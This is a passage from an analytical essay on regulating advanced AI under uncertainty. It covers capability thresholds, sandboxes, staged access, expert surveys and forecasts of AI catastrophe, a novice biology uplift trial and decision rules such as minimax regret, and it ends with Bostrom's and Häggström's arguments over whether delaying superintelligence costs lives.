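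The tests in this model are crude. A system with a 20 per cent chance of killing everyone passes four times out of five, so the tests mainly catch systems that are obviously terrible. Tests also become rare when research slows down, and if research removes 2 per cent of the risk a year, the next one is about 11 years away. Bostrom finds that testing improves outcomes only slightly in percentage terms, which he attributes to having made the tests infrequent and insensitive. He adds that they help only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

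### Thresholds, sandboxes and staged access

Developers and governments have applied these ideas to AI in several ways. One is the capability threshold. The developer names a dangerous ability, such as being able to help a person with basic scientific training make a biological weapon, and commits to stronger safeguards before it trains or releases a model with that ability. Anthropic published the first such policy in 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with similar ones.

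The commitment is attractive because people don't need to agree on when the danger will arrive. A sceptic who thinks no model will reach the threshold for decades can accept it because he expects it to have little effect on him, and someone who expects a model to reach the threshold next year can accept it because it will soon apply.

A developer also has to act before a model reaches the dangerous level. Suppose that a score of 80 on some test means real danger, that the developer tests every three months, and that scores rise 4 points between tests. If the safeguards take six months to build, the developer should start building them at 68, which allows 4 points for progress between tests and 8 for progress during construction. If progress doubles in speed, the developer should start at 56. A fixed threshold can therefore become unsafe when progress speeds up, so somebody has to review it.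 By the standard of McCray and colleagues, a threshold is planned adaptation only if the developer has committed to such a review and to collecting evidence for it. A company that writes its own thresholds can also loosen them, and some developers have already revised theirs.

In a regulatory sandbox, companies try out new products under a regulator's supervision, often with some rules relaxed. Britain's financial regulator opened one of the first in 2016, and the EU's AI Act requires member states to set them up for AI. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) propose a two-stage policy in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*. The regulator first decides whether a system can go straight to the public or must spend time in a sandbox, then uses what it has learned to approve or withdraw the system.

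They find that this works better than taxing developers for the harm they cause, because developers and regulators disagree about the risk. For example, a regulator might think a system has a 10 per cent chance of doing $100 million of damage, while its developer puts the chance at 1 per cent. The developer expects to pay $1 million, not $10 million, and may release a system that the regulator would hold back. A tax ten times higher would correct this but would be far too high for a developer who shared the regulator's view, and the regulator can't tell which kind of developer it is dealing with.

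Staged access means releasing a system to a few people first and to more people later. OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in four sizes between February and November 2019, starting with the smallest. Before the last step, it reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The choice of early users determines what a developer can learn. If only hospitals have access, the developer may learn a lot about misdiagnoses and nothing about misuse by terrorists. Staged access therefore most resembles the small trial in the example when the danger is accidental. For deliberate misuse, a developer learns more by paying experts to attack the system.

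### Capture, delay and uncertainty

Critics of adaptive regulation worry about capture, in which regulators come to serve the companies they regulate. Every review gives an industry another chance to lobby, and a company with a permanent legal department can take part in more reviews than a charity can. McCray and colleagues speculate that this is why public-interest groups seldom ask for reviews, even of rules they dislike. The problem could be worse with AI, because developers hold most of the evidence and employ many of the people who understand it. Separating the assessment from the decision, as the American air-quality and aviation programmes do, helps only if the assessors can get the data without the developer's consent.

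Another worry is that rules will never tighten. By the time evidence of harm arrives, people may depend on the technology, as with the hospital that has reorganised its work around a model. Gans bases his own doubts about reversibility on nuclear power. The US Navy chose light-water reactors for its submarines, and private companies then developed that design while other designs fell behind, even though one of them was probably safer. He recommends funding alternative AI designs so that regulators have something to switch to. The air-quality programme shows that standards can tighten, but Makena stayed on the market for four years after its trial failed.

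This weakness matters a great deal to the case for adopting early. In the reversible version of Gans's model, full adoption is best if the chance of harm is below 0.49. That limit falls to 0.40 if there is only an even chance that the government will act on the evidence, and to 0.33, the same as with no learning, if it will never act. Governments may also try to leave the learning to others. Gans notes that they can learn from each other's adoption policies, which usually leads to too little learning overall.

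Companies, by contrast, worry that rules will change too often. One of the main questions at the conference that produced *Planning Adaptive Risk Regulation* was how they can cope with flexible rules. Suppose a developer spends $100 million on a secure testing centre that would earn $12 million a year for ten years, for a profit of $20 million, ignoring interest. A one-in-three chance that new rules will make the centre useless after five years cuts expected earnings by $20 million, which eliminates the expected profit. McCray and colleagues suspect that many companies would prefer a badly designed rule to one that keeps changing. Regulators also have reasons to prefer stable rules, since a rule that might soon be gone is hard to enforce and an agency that reverses itself can look weak.

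A government can reduce this uncertainty by announcing review dates, the evidence that would change the rule, and a period for companies to adjust. But the more it promises, the less freely it can respond to something it didn't foresee.

Liability is one way to avoid frequent rule changes. *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans 2024) also assumes that people learn about harm only through use, and finds that making companies pay for harm afterwards often works better than restricting them beforehand. A company that expects to pay for any harm has to consider how likely it is, even if no regulator has thought of it. But this works only up to the amount the company can pay. A company worth $10 billion loses the same amount whether a disaster costs $10 billion or $1 trillion.

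## Can AI risks be given probabilities good enough to compare?

A company that is liable for harm and a regulator writing the first version of a rule both need some idea of how likely the harm is. Because there are no past AI catastrophes to count, researchers have mostly estimated the probability of one by asking people. The answers range from well under 1 per cent to about 50 per cent. For some narrower dangers, such as AI's help with laboratory work or fraud, researchers can measure part of the risk.

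### Asking AI researchers

AI Impacts, a Berkeley research group, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to its *FAQ*. It published its latest results only in September 2026. For that survey, the group wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in 2023 in one of six leading AI conferences and journals, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian news site. About 10 per cent replied, and 1,580 respondents remained after the group removed people it had invited by mistake.

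One question asked for the probability that future AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 10 per cent, up from 5 per cent in 2023. The mean was higher, at 18.3 per cent, because a minority gave very high figures. *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, by the political commentator Richard Hanania, reports that a quarter of the researchers said 1 per cent or less and a quarter said 25 per cent or more. In the workplace-air dispute that Arnold described, a much smaller disagreement about one number was enough to reverse the verdict.

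The low response rate adds to the uncertainty. Across three versions of the question, 51 per cent of the 1,489 people who answered gave a figure of at least 10 per cent. The share for the whole mailing list would be about 4 per cent if everyone else would have given a figure below 10 per cent, and about 96 per cent if they would all have given at least 10 per cent. Neither extreme is plausible, but the answers alone don't show how much the people who didn't answer differ from those who did. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported criticism that the 2023 round leaned towards alarm. AI Impacts thinks people have underestimated how robust its method is.

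The sample may also miss some of the most worried people. Portfolio notes that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies publish less and less. *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, an article on the Czech site SMARTmania, describes interviews with twelve current and former employees of such companies. Geoffrey Irving, who worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at about 50 per cent, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10 per cent or more. But the interviewers found their subjects through personal contacts, and safety staff were over-represented.

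### How much the wording matters

Small changes in a question can change the answer a lot. In the journal version of the 2023 survey, Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart report that between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, depending on how the question was asked.

The effect on dates is much larger. In the 2024 round, researchers gave a 50 per cent chance that by 2042 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. When the survey team asked instead when machines could take over every occupation, the date was 2098. The two dates are 56 years apart, although they ought to be close because occupations consist of tasks. Portfolio reports that the team can't fully explain the gap. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, the gap in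 the 2023 round was more than 69 years.

Portfolio mentions a separate study that put open-ended questions to more than 4,000 AI researchers, and only 3 per cent named existential risk as their main concern. This doesn't contradict the AI Impacts result, since someone can put extinction at 10 per cent and still worry more, day to day, about false information. But it shows that asking about extinction partly prompts the concern that a survey records.

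Estimates also depend on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports answers to an adapted version of the AI Impacts question from people arriving at a Harvard event. The median answer fell in the band from 40 to 60 per cent, but these people had chosen to attend an event about AI risk, so their answers are weak evidence of what the public thinks. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports a median of 10 per cent across 241 AI models. The models have probably absorbed the surveys from their training data, so the study warns against treating their answers as independent confirmation.

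The surveys are good evidence that many researchers don't consider the danger negligible, but they are poor evidence of its size and don't show what a regulator should do. When AI Impacts asked researchers which pace of development would make them most optimistic, 34 per cent chose a faster pace, 34 per cent a slower one and 29 per cent the current one.

### Forecasting panels and their record

A forecasting tournament gives people more time to think than a survey does, pays them for it, and later checks some of their forecasts. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, gathered 169 participants. They included experts on particular dangers and superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* describes four months of forecasting in four stages, with rewards for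 accuracy and for arguments that improved other people's forecasts. The two groups still disagreed after months of discussion, with the experts' median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 at about 3 per cent and the superforecasters' at about 0.4 per cent.

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. These questions covered near-term matters such as AI benchmarks, renewable energy and nuclear weapons. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups had been about equally accurate overall, so their records give no reason to prefer either the 3 per cent estimate or the 0.4 per cent one.

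Both groups had underestimated AI progress. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6 per cent. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. The AI Impacts surveys show a similar pattern, although their main question hasn't resolved. Their median forecast for when machines would outperform people at every task was 2061 in 2016 and 2059 in 2022, then fell to 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024.

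*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* mentions an older suspicion that forecasters place human-level AI 15 to 25 years away no matter when they are asked. The 2024 forecast of 18 years fits that pattern, but the 2016 forecast of 45 years doesn't, so the researchers do seem to have changed their minds.

If forecasters underestimate progress, they may also underestimate danger, because most think that faster progress is riskier. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports on a panel that the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed in May and June 2026. The institute asked for the probability that AI would directly cause the deaths of more than 10 per cent of the world's population within five years. It asked this for two scenarios, one where AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030 and one where it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical work.

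| Median expert's chance of such a catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

This is closer to what risk-risk analysis needs, because it compares two situations. But the 8 percentage points in the last column do not measure the benefit of slowing AI down. A world where progress is slow because the technology is hard differs from one where a government has slowed it by law while rivals carry on. So far the panel has estimated only the risks of AI. The institute planned to ask about the benefits in its next round.

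The forecasts also allow for regulation that doesn't exist yet. The median expert gave a 50 per cent chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Some panellists expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules before a catastrophe could kill 10 per cent of humanity. A government that cited the low figures as a reason not to regulate would be relying on forecasts that partly assume regulation.

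Panels disagree partly because they define catastrophe differently. The same experts gave a 62 per cent chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that 272 experts in a study by MIT researchers judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10 per cent likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. The institute's figure for the same date was 1 per cent or less, but for a catastrophe that would kill about 800 million people. The MIT study counted any event with more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy.

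The MIT panel also estimated the risks after cost-effective precautions. Every estimate fell, but five stayed above 10 per cent. Regulators need this kind of before-and-after comparison, but here both sets of figures are opinions.

### Novices in a biology laboratory

Researchers can test whether AI helps people with the skills an attack would require. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) studied 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone on five tasks that model how a laboratory makes a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless one used in gene therapy. A random half could use the internet but not AI. The others could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that normally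 block dangerous biology questions switched off.

The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The difference could easily be due to chance. Because there were so few successes, the 95 per cent interval for the ratio of the success rate with AI to the rate without it runs from 0.24 to 2.62. If people without AI succeed 6.6 per cent of the time, people with it might succeed about 2 to 17 per cent of the time.

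Because the main result was so imprecise, the team later pooled the evidence from all five tasks and estimated that AI users would succeed 1.42 times as often on a typical task of this kind (interval 0.74 to 2.62). The team chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it deserves less weight than the planned one. Other findings also point to a modest benefit. People with AI got further at 21 of the 22 steps the team tracked, and they learned to grow cells about six days sooner. But the models often recommended the wrong genetic sequences and materials, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

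The trial tested models from the middle of 2025, and a later model that didn't make those mistakes might help much more. It also didn't cover determined experts, who might get more from a model because they can spot its errors, or less because they already know most of what it could tell them. Novices who worked together, or for a year, might also do better. The trial measured only whether people could do the work, not how many would try, which depends on attackers' choices.

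Even so, the trial helps fill in one of the missing estimates in the AI table. Suppose that without AI there is a 1 in 5,000 chance each year that a novice kills a million people (an invented figure), and that the trial's ratio applies to the whole attack. Unrestricted AI would then add about 1 in 12,000 to the yearly chance. The earlier break-even calculation found that a billion-dollar rule against an attack of this size must cut the chance by 1 in 10,000, so a rule that removed all of AI's help would fall just short of breaking even. At the top of the trial's interval, AI would add about 1 in 3,100, and the rule would easily justify its cost. At the bottom, AI would slightly hinder the attacker. People who disagree about the rule can now argue about the 1 in 5,000 and the ratio, and a bigger trial with current models would narrow the range for the ratio.

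### Cybercrime

Cybercrime is easier still, because victims report losses every year. The FBI recorded losses of $10.3 billion in 2022 and nearly $21 billion in 2025. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel expected the following totals.

| Losses reported to the FBI | 2026 | 2028 | 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow AI progress | $25 billion | $35 billion | $46 billion |
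| Rapid AI progress | $31 billion | $50 billion | $70 billion |

By 2031 the difference is $24 billion a year, so a rule costing $1 billion would cover its cost that year by preventing about a twenty-fourth of the extra losses. These forecasts can soon be checked, because the FBI publishes new totals every year. There is already reason to think they are low, since losses grew by about 27 per cent a year from 2022 to 2025, but the forecast for rapid progress implies growth of only about 22 per cent a year to 2031. The experts may have expected defences to improve, or they may have been too cautious, as forecasters were about the Olympiad.

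The totals are incomplete because many victims never report a loss. A figure based on ordinary fraud is also a poor guide to the risk of an attack that shuts down a power grid.

Analysts can also estimate losses by multiplying the number of criminal groups, the attacks each group makes, the share that succeed and the average loss. Tests of AI models mainly help estimate the share that succeed. If each of the four estimates could be 20 per cent too high or too low, the errors would compound, and the product could be anywhere from about 0.4 to 2.1 times the central figure. That range is wide, but it is much narrower than the range of opinion about extinction, and many rules would get the same result, pass or fail, anywhere within it.

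### Testing a plan against many futures

Where no such range exists, analysts can start with a plan instead of agreeing on the probabilities and then ranking the options, as they usually do. Robert Lempert and his colleagues at the RAND Corporation developed this approach, called robust decision making, for problems such as climate change.

1. The analysts take a plan that somebody has proposed and list the things nobody knows, such as future rainfall or the price of energy.
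2. They simulate the plan in hundreds or thousands of futures, each with a different combination of those unknowns.
3. They look for what the futures in which the plan fails have in common.
4. They change the plan to deal with those conditions and test it again.

Lempert and David Groves used the method for a water agency in southern California. The agency's plan became very expensive in futures that combined much less rain, a larger than expected fall in imported water and less rain soaking into the ground. A revised plan, in which the agency would watch supplies and invest more if they fell short, avoided more than 80 per cent of those expensive outcomes. The officials only had to decide whether a dry future was likely enough to prepare for, which is easier than agreeing on how likely it was.

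### Release, staged access or holding back

The same approach works on a small scale for an AI model. Suppose a developer has built a model that may be benign or harmful. The developer can release it, give access in stages or hold it back. The payoffs are invented and combine all the benefits and harms to society.

| Option | If the model is benign | If it is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Release | 100 | −1,000 |
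| Staged access | 70 | −60 |
| Hold back | 0 | 0 |

If *p* is the chance that the model is harmful, release is worth 100 − 1,100*p* on average and staged access is worth 70 − 130*p*. Release is best if *p* is below about 3 per cent (where 30 = 970*p*). Staged access is best from there up to about 54 per cent (where 130*p* = 70), and holding back is best above that.

People who put the chance at 5 per cent and people who put it at 50 per cent therefore agree on staged access. If the quartiles of the AI Impacts survey referred to this model, the researchers at 10 and 25 per cent would both choose staged access, and only the one at 1 per cent would choose release. (They don't refer to it. The survey asked about all future AI, and the chance that any one model causes a catastrophe should be much lower.)

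Minimax regret uses no probabilities at all. It is usually credited to the American statistician Leonard Savage, writing in 1951. The regret of an option is the difference between its payoff and the best payoff available in the same case, and the rule picks the option whose largest regret is smallest. If the model is benign, the best payoff is 100, so staged access has a regret of 30 and holding back a regret of 100. If the model is harmful, the best payoff is 0, so release has a regret of 1,000 and staged access a regret of 60. The largest regret is therefore 1,000 for release, 100 for holding back and 60 for staged access, so the rule picks staged access. Maximin would pick holding back, without counting the benefits this gives up.

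Staged access does well partly because of its assumed payoffs, which are also uncertain. Vetting might let some misusers through, which would make the harmful case worse, or the few people with access might produce little benefit. The next table shows how the plan performs against both problems.

| Staged access pays, if benign | If harmful | Chance of harm at which staged access is best |
|---|---|---|
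| 70 | −60 | 3% to 54% |
| 70 | −300 | 4% to 19% |
| 20 | −60 | 8% to 25% |
| 20 | −300 | Never |

Staged access is still the best option if only one of these problems occurs, though for a narrower range of probabilities. If both occur, the developer should release the model if the chance of harm is below about 9 per cent and otherwise hold it back. So before choosing staged access, the developer should check whether the vetting works and whether the early users include people who can do something valuable with the model. Both are easier to investigate than the probability of a catastrophe.

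### What the list leaves out

Minimax regret is sensitive to which cases and options the analyst lists. For example, the analyst might add a third case, in which the model is harmful and a terrorist gets through the vetting, so that staged access has a payoff of −500. Or the analyst might add a fourth option, spending the money on defences against the attacks the model might help with. This option has a payoff of 50 if the model is harmful, because the defences also stop attackers who use other models, and −100 if the model is benign, because the money is wasted.

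| Largest regret | Original list | With the terrorist case | With the defence option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,050 |
| Staged access | 60 | 500 | 110 |
| Hold back | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Build defences | | | 200 |

Each addition changes the choice from staged access to holding back. In the last column this happens even though nobody chooses the new option and the payoffs of the old ones don't change. Many decision theorists consider this a defect, because whether staged access is better than holding back shouldn't depend on a third option that nobody wants. A lobbyist who understood the rule could change the result by proposing options he didn't expect anyone to adopt.

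Under minimax regret, the terrorist case has as much influence as any other, however unlikely it is. If the model has a 10 per cent chance of being harmful, staged access has the highest expected value even if vetting fails every time, at 13 compared with −10 for release and 0 for holding back. Minimax regret still rules it out. Someone therefore has to judge whether a case is realistic enough to include, as with Gardiner's version of maximin.

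Robust decision making has a milder form of the same weakness. Because it tests thousands of futures, no single one decides the result, but it can't test a plan against a danger that nobody has thought to simulate. The water agency knew it had to worry about rain, imports and groundwater. For advanced AI, people disagree about which unknowns belong on the list, so those who write it should hold different views about where the danger lies.

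## Does the drug-lag argument carry over to delaying advanced AI?

In the example of a developer deciding whether to release a model, holding back a benign one lost benefits worth 100, an invented figure. Critics of slow drug approval tried to measure losses of this kind. Bostrom's case against a long delay has the same form as theirs, since people die while a regulator waits and hardly anyone counts them. But the drug critics had some advantages that nobody has when estimating the losses from delaying superintelligence.

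### Nothing to compare the delay with

Wardell could measure the American drug lag because British patients already had the drugs. He could count the drugs and compare the dates when they became available in each country. No country has superintelligence, so any estimate of the harm a delay would cause is a forecast.

Economists can sometimes measure the loss when a government withholds an existing AI system. When Italy blocked ChatGPT for most of April 2023, for example, they could compare Italian programmers with programmers elsewhere. That comparison can show what programmers lose in a month without a chatbot, but not how many patients would die if a far more capable system arrived ten years later.

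The FDA's critics were also arguing about drugs that already existed. Practolol turned out to damage patients' eyes, but doctors could study it. Delaying superintelligence by a year would lead to 62 million deaths only if a superintelligence could cure almost everything and the cures reached almost everyone. If each condition has an independent 50% chance of being true, and the delay leads to no deaths when either is false, the expected number of deaths falls to 15.5 million. That is still an enormous loss, but a quarter of the original figure, and the 50% chances are guesses too.

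### A mistake that reaches everyone

A bad drug mostly harms the people who take it. Antibiotics are an exception, because their overuse breeds resistant bacteria that infect other people, but no approved drug has threatened everybody at once. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, reject the comparison between AI and a new drug because with AI "the risks are not localized but global". They want developers to go slowly enough to reduce existential risk to a negligible level, such as 0.001 per cent per century.

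Such a strict limit makes sense only if extinction is much worse than the same number of separate deaths. If a year's delay lowered the chance of extinction from 0.01 to 0.001 per cent, it would save about 740,000 of the world's 8.2 billion people on average. But if superintelligence would have prevented even a fiftieth of that year's deaths, the delay would also lead to 1.24 million deaths.

One commenter on the forum where Bostrom posted his paper compared launching advanced AI with a programme that would kill 97 per cent of people and give the rest 1,400 years of life. Life expectancy would be the same under this programme as under a launch with a 97 per cent chance of killing everyone. Almost everybody would find the programme horrible, but the launch is worse to anyone who cares even slightly about later generations, because the programme leaves survivors who can have children. Bostrom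 replied that he didn't intend his simplest model to show which risks are acceptable, and that killing people by lottery might be wrong in a way that allowing technology to progress isn't, even if the outcomes are the same. His reply is reasonable, but it means that life expectancy alone isn't enough to decide when to launch.

Drug regulators can also recover from their mistakes. If 2 per cent of the drugs an agency approves turn out to be dangerous, it can withdraw them, and the other 98 per cent keep helping patients. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said that he would accept a 2 per cent chance of extinction from continued AI development. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) warns against applying a figure like this to each new model separately. If each release carried a 2 per cent risk of extinction, humanity would more likely be extinct than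 alive after 35 releases.

### Who decides for the patient

A heart patient chooses whether to have the operation, but AI developers don't ask the people they put at risk. Häggström's 2025 paper compares these developers with a taxi driver who wants to jump an opening bridge to save five minutes, with a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone in the car. Unlike the developers, the driver asks his passengers first.

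In his response to Bostrom, Häggström complains that the timing paper contains "not a word about consent". He expects that most people would refuse even a 1 per cent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for a chance to live to 1,000, though he cites no survey. He considers it paternalistic to reply that these people misunderstand their own interests. He doesn't oppose all paternalism, but he rejects imposing a 95 per cent risk of killing everyone for the sake of much longer lives. In Bostrom's simpler models, launching immediately is sometimes the best choice even at that level of risk.

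He asks for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, not of every person. In medicine, informed consent means that the patient can refuse, but if every person on earth could refuse a technology, no project that affected many people could go ahead. Getting majority consent would take elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it, and in 2025 he saw no such elections.

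In the forum discussion, Bostrom answered a similar objection from Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher. Kulveit argued that Bostrom's surgery analogy leaves out what the patient wants, as if a planner could decide when to operate. He said people may want their children to be happy, or the world not to end, or to live in a world they understand. Bostrom replied that the patient presumably makes the final decision, and that analyzing the trade-offs can help her make it. Likewise, he can work out the consequences of different launch dates without claiming that he or anyone else should choose one. He also expects the processes that determine the outcome to be neither morally ideal nor fully legitimate, so he is mainly interested in how various groups might nudge them.

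This is a good defence of writing the paper, but it doesn't answer Häggström's question of whether a company may launch without asking anyone. The people who would die during a pause haven't agreed to it either, and a woman with terminal cancer might well vote against it. If launching and pausing both required everyone's agreement, a government could do neither, which is the paralysis Sunstein found in the strong precautionary principle. A majority vote avoids this, so Häggström's proposal fits the decision better than the analogy with a single patient.

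Other commenters disagreed about whether delaying a cure harms anyone. One argued that nobody sues a scientist who retires a year before she would have discovered a cure. Another, who favours faster AI development, answered that a pause is more like holding a gun to a surgeon's head. A regulator who blocks a finished drug is fairly close to the gunman. A pause on AI is somewhere between the scientist and the gunman, because the government uses force but the cure doesn't exist yet and may never exist. Risk-risk analysis counts the deaths in both cases, but the difference matters to people who think a government needs a stronger reason to cause a death than to let one happen.

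### What a pause would withhold

Proposals for a pause generally target stronger models and leave existing ones in use. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a detailed scenario presented as a recommendation rather than a prediction, has the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes the aim as slowing development so that the world is ready when superintelligence comes. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, told Semafor "We're not exactly de-growthers". According to *Plan A by AI 2040*, a LessWrong discussion of the scenario, AI's cognitive abilities keep improving until around 2035, when they almost stop increasing. Hospitals and laboratories would presumably keep the systems they already had.

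PauseAI, a campaign group, would set a much stricter limit and stop the training of any model more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. Even this proposal exempts narrow systems, such as those that look for cancer in medical images.

A pause would therefore forgo whatever stronger general models would achieve beyond what existing and narrow models can. That loss could still be large, but it depends on how often a lack of discoveries holds medicine back. A commenter on *The costs of caution*, a forum post about the downsides of slowing AI, argued that adding many more researchers would bring diminishing returns because the number of researchers often isn't the main limit. Testing and distributing the Covid-19 vaccines, for example, took much longer than designing them. Moderna designed its vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, but regulators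 authorised it only in December, after a trial with tens of thousands of volunteers. Two years after the design, only about a tenth of people in low-income countries had received a dose of any Covid-19 vaccine. Tuberculosis killed about 1.25 million people in 2023, although antibiotics cure most cases.

Drugs that companies have developed with AI show a similar pattern. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the target for rentosertib, a drug for a disease that scars the lungs, and to design the molecule. The company says it went from looking for a target to a first safety trial in about 30 months, which is unusually fast. It then took more than three years to publish results from a 12-week trial in which 71 patients took the drug or a placebo. Lung capacity rose by an average of 98 millilitres in the group on the highest dose and fell by 20 in the placebo group. This is promising, but the groups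 were small and the drug still needed larger, longer trials. Recursion, another company that uses AI to find drugs, abandoned one of its leading candidates in May 2025 after longer follow-up failed to confirm early signs of benefit. Two drugs are weak evidence about a superintelligence, which might design much better ones or find ways to shorten trials.

Bostrom accepts part of this. He doubts that systems just short of AGI would quickly lower death rates, because new treatments need extensive trials and then time to reach most of the world. But in his models, death rates fall to the level of a healthy 20-year-old as soon as a superintelligence launches successfully, although testing and manufacturing treatments would presumably still take time.

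Slow trials don't necessarily reduce the harm from a delay, though. Suppose a superintelligence would find a cure in 2030 and testing and manufacturing would take another eight years. Patients would get the cure in 2038, or in 2039 if the launch came a year later. The delay does less harm if people use the extra time to build factories and expand trials, or if researchers already have more promising drugs than they can test. If hospitals can test 100 drugs a year and existing AI systems have already proposed 500 good ones, hospitals would be just as busy during a year without a stronger system. The only loss would be the difference in quality between those drugs and the ones a stronger system would have proposed.

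Several commenters asked why Bostrom didn't estimate the chance that people will live longer even without superintelligence, which would justify a longer wait. He replied that AI short of superintelligence might speed up longevity medicine, which he sees as another reason to pause as late as possible.

### The break-even for one year

About 62 million people die each year. If a one-year delay cost all of those lives, it would have to save as many by reducing the risk of extinction:

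62 million ÷ 8.2 billion = 0.76 per cent

So the delay saves lives on balance if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than 0.76 percentage points. If superintelligence would have prevented only a tenth of the deaths, the threshold is 0.08 points. The next table also gives thresholds for a ten-year delay, like the one in *AI 2040*, assuming today's death rate.

| Share of deaths superintelligence would have prevented | Cut in extinction risk needed: one-year delay | Cut needed: ten-year delay |
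|---|---|---|
| All | 0.76 points | 7.6 points |
| Half | 0.38 | 3.8 |
| A tenth | 0.08 | 0.76 |
| A hundredth | 0.008 | 0.08 |

Whether a delay can achieve this depends partly on how much risk there is to remove. The median researcher in the latest AI Impacts survey put the chance of extinction or a similar catastrophe at 10 per cent. If all of that is extinction risk, a one-year delay would have to remove about a thirteenth of it to break even in the top row, and a ten-year delay about three-quarters. The median superforecaster in the 2022 tournament put the risk of extinction at 0.4 per cent. At that level, a one-year delay wouldn't be worth the deaths in the top row even if it removed all the risk. In the third row, it would have to remove about a fifth of the risk to break even.

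The top row probably doesn't apply to *AI 2040*, because AI keeps improving until about 2035 and some of the medical benefits would arrive anyway. Someone who thinks superintelligence would have prevented a tenth of the deaths, and who accepts the researchers' 10 per cent estimate of the risk, should support the ten-year delay if it removes more than a thirteenth of that risk. But nobody has good evidence about how fast safety research reduces the risk.

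Counting years of life instead of deaths can lower the threshold, because most people who die in a given year are old. Suppose ordinary medical progress would give each of them ten more years, while the average person alive has 40 years left. The threshold for a one-year delay then falls from 0.76 to 0.19 percentage points if AI would have saved everyone who dies that year, and to 0.02 if it would have saved a tenth of them. If a superintelligence could stop ageing, the threshold would return to 0.76, because an 85-year-old who died during the delay would lose as many centuries as anyone else.

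Counting future people lowers the threshold much further. If one more generation of the same size counts equally, it halves to 0.38. Häggström cites an estimate by Bostrom that 10 million billion people could still live on earth. If all of them count, a one-year delay is worthwhile even if it lowers the chance of extinction by only 1 in 160 million. Hendrycks and colleagues similarly argue that extinction could deprive humanity of access to every galaxy, in reply to some enthusiasts for rapid development who say that each year of delay puts one more out of reach. Häggström, however, regards future people as an impractical detour in arguments about AI, since the danger threatens people alive now. He also distrusts calculations that multiply tiny probabilities by enormous numbers.

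People can also give later generations some weight without treating them as equals. One commenter reran Bostrom's simplest timing model, assuming that people would give up a tenth of their own life expectancy for future generations. The best launch date came at least four years later in every case, and often ten to twenty years later.

### Bostrom's death rate

The break-even calculation also reveals a problem in Bostrom's models. He converts an average of 40 remaining years into a constant 2.5 per cent chance of dying each year. Among 8.2 billion people, that would mean about 205 million deaths a year, more than three times the actual number. In reality, relatively few of the people now alive will die next year, and many more will die in the years around 2070.

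Bostrom's death rate is much too high for the next few decades. This makes little difference in a choice between launching now and never launching, because only the total number of years of life matters. But a decision about whether to wait one more year depends on the chance of dying in that year, which is about 0.76 per cent. Suppose the risk from launching is 20 per cent, research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, and there is no discounting. With Bostrom's death rate, his formula gives a best wait of 8 months, when the risk has fallen to about 19 per cent. With the actual rate, it gives about 11 years, when the risk has fallen to about 6 per cent. The best wait is probably somewhat shorter, since people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age. Even so, the advice to pause only briefly depends heavily on Bostrom's death rate.

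### A real cost of unknown size

The FDA's critics were right that regulators should count the lives lost to delay. A government that counts only the catastrophes an AI pause might prevent makes the mistake they criticised. Someone can think hard about those deaths and still favour a pause, as did one commenter on *The costs of caution* who had considered the question while his wife was dying.

The drug-lag studies can't show how many deaths would result from delaying advanced AI. Delaying superintelligence by a year could lead to anywhere from almost no additional deaths to 62 million. Researchers could narrow this range by tracking how many drugs from current AI systems succeed in trials, whether AI makes the trials shorter, and how quickly new treatments reach poor countries. A government could collect this evidence during a pause, or before deciding on one.

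Every figure in the break-even table also assumes that a pause delays superintelligence everywhere. If a less careful rival keeps developing it, patients may lose little, but the risk of extinction may not fall and could rise.

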